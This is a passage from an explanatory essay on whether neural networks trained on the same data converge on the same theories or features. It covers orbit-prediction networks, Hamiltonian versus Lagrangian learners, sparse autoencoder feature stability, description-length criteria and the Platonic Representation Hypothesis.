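When the network's memory holds two positions, it encodes the force, as in Newton's theory, but when it holds 100, it encodes the ellipse, as in Kepler's. Both theories predict the same motion for one planet around a fixed sun, so the training data fit both equally well. The length of the memory determines which one the network learns, much as a prior determines which ontology is favored among those that predict the same observations.

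The two theories differ in content, but only in situations that the training data leave out. A second heavy planet, for example, would disturb the ellipse, while the law of gravitation would still apply, so this isn't gauge-like redundancy in general. The Newtonian networks didn't predict better, either. The networks with longer memories made smaller errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

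### Do networks trained on the same physics learn the same theory?

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, whereas Liu's networks differed in design. Each network learns a function S of position x and velocity y for each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum. A final layer shared by all the systems then combines 172 expressions built from the derivatives of S to predict the acceleration.

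Physicists have two standard choices for S. The Hamiltonian is kinetic plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian, in simple cases, is kinetic minus potential energy. For a spring with unit mass and stiffness, these are

$$H = \tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac12 x^2, \qquad L = \tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac12 x^2.$$

The acceleration is −∂H/∂x in the Hamiltonian description and ∂L/∂x in the Lagrangian one, and both equal −x. A network trained only on springs can use either description.

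One such network gave significant weight to 42 expressions, although −x alone would have been enough. Its S was roughly quadratic, so its second derivatives were constants and many expressions were multiples of x. Only the total of these multiples affects the prediction, so the network can divide that total among them in any way. This is gauge-like redundancy. The layer can also contain idle structure. If S has no term that mixes x and y, its mixed derivative is zero, so the weight on an expression multiplied by that derivative can have any value.

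Adding other systems removes some of this freedom. A pendulum's S isn't quadratic, so expressions that were interchangeable for the spring make different predictions for the pendulum. As Fu and colleagues added systems, the number of expressions with significant weight fell. Whether a difference between two networks is a matter of convention therefore depends on the range of situations they have to predict.

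The 50 networks trained on each system had very different weights, but in most of them a single component explained more than 80% of the variation in the final layer's activity. These components were strongly correlated across networks. A few correlations were close to −1, which means only that the sign was reversed.

On springs and simple pendulums, more than 90% of the networks learned an S close to the Hamiltonian. On more complex systems, they shifted towards the Lagrangian. This is partly because the data contained velocities, whereas Hamilton's equations use momentum, and in relativistic systems momentum isn't proportional to velocity. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian expressions fitted the network with an R² of 0.97 and the Hamiltonian ones with 0.73. For a relativistic spring, the values were 0.9999 and 0.9995, too close to show much.

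Even the Lagrangian isn't unique. With subscripts for derivatives, it predicts the acceleration

$$\dot y = \frac{S_x - S_{xy}\,y}{S_{yy}}.$$

Adding y·g(x) to S, for any smooth function g, increases both terms in the numerator by y·g′(x), and these increases cancel. Two networks could therefore learn visibly different functions and still have the same theory. The design also limits how much they can disagree, because every theory must consist of one function and its derivatives, which leaves less freedom than a general-purpose network has.

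### Features that change between runs

In these physics experiments, researchers knew which quantities to look for. When they don't, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into simpler parts. It approximates a list of activity values **h** as

$$\mathbf{h} \approx W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b},$$

where each column of W is a direction called a feature, and the numbers in **z** give each feature's strength. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping most entries of **z** at zero. The set of features is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than **h** has entries. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

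In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. The order of features is a convention, so they paired each feature with its best match in the other dictionary. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions for reading the activity had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and their directions for reconstructing it did too.

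Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside words.

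The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others duplicated what was already there and helped only when they replaced existing features. The researchers also trained another sparse autoencoder on the features, which broke down a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

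All these dictionaries describe the same network, so their disagreements aren't disagreements between models of the world. Some are gauge-like. If a group of features lies in one plane, two dictionaries can cover the plane with different directions, as two map-makers can draw different axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes a related ambiguity, that no training method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Dictionaries differ in content when one leaves out information that another includes, and a feature that never becomes active is idle structure.

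Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to measure how much of the instability comes from the choice of directions. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. About half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

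Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the space they covered together was similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features cover roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown every unstable feature arises this way.

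More training doesn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments. A plausible interpretation doesn't show that a feature is reliable either. Dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features with convincing descriptions, but very few of these features were stable. The November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features recur between runs, and recommends reporting their stability.

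### Choosing features by description length

If several dictionaries reconstruct a network's activity equally well, we could prefer the one that describes it in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed this as an alternative to using as few active features as possible. If k features are active out of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the description takes roughly

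$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A typical GPT-2 dictionary has 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits per strength, it needs about 1,405 bits for each word or word fragment. Sending all 768 activity values directly, at the same precision, would take 5,376 bits.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 words or fragments, so only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length with this dictionary as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. Multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them produces the larger figure. The typical dictionary still gives a shorter description, even without counting the bits needed to store the enormous one.

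Minimizing description length can also prevent features from splitting unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time, independently. Encoding them separately takes 0.94 bits on average. Using three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both", reduces the average number of active features but takes 0.95 bits. If A and B are still each active 10% of the time but occur together 9% of the time, the three features take only 0.60 bits, so a separate feature for "both" is worthwhile.

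However, the answer depends on the code. Leask and colleagues imagine shapes in three colours and three forms, and we assume that all nine combinations are equally common. A dictionary can have six features, such as "blue" and "square", or nine, such as "blue square". If we encode each feature separately, each shape takes 5.5 bits with six features and 4.5 with nine, so the nine-feature dictionary is better. But a code that uses the fact that each shape has exactly one colour and one form needs 3.2 bits with either dictionary. The six-feature dictionary is then better because it has fewer directions to store. The choice of language affects which concepts look simplest, as it did for the edges and faces of the cube.

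### What identical predictions determine

A dictionary's features may vary while the activity they describe stays fixed. Between two networks, the activity itself can vary. By Lee and Kondor's theorem, if the output scores always match, the last-layer activities **h** and **h**′ differ only by a linear map and a shift. When there is no shift, this follows from the equation

$$W\mathbf{h} = W'\mathbf{h}'.$$

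Here W and W′ are the matrices that turn activity into scores. If each has independent columns, we can solve for either activity in terms of the other.

If a linear probe can read a concept from one of these layers, a probe with different weights can read it from the other. Distances between items may still differ. Suppose three items have activity (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is nearest to the first. If another network triples the first coordinate and divides it by three in its last step, the second item moves to (3, 0) and the third becomes nearest to the first. Both networks make the same predictions, so this difference in distances and neighbours is gauge-like.

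So if two networks place the same inputs near each other, identical predictions alone can't explain it. The data, the design or the training method must also favour similar coordinates. Representations in earlier layers can also differ non-linearly, as "black" and "mine" do in Othello.

### Do capable models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

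The evidence for agreement depends on how we measure similarity. One method is to give photographs to an image network and their captions to a language model, find each item's nearest neighbours in both, and count how many match. Global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compare the whole pattern of similarities between items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. The growth in global similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this agreement is about which items are neighbours,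 not how far apart they are. The differences in distance may be a matter of convention, as in the example with three items, but we can't assume so because these networks have different tasks.

The correction is disputed. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the growth in CKA can also disappear because of the correction for this maximum. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

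Even strong convergence might not show that the networks have found the one correct ontology. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests the more modest reading that different models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Networks trained on photographs and text made by people could agree because their data share a source.

Most of this evidence comes from networks for images and language. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on networks that predict the effects of actions. It may not hold for them, since networks trained on the same orbits in the orbit experiments favoured forces or ellipses depending on how many past positions they could use.
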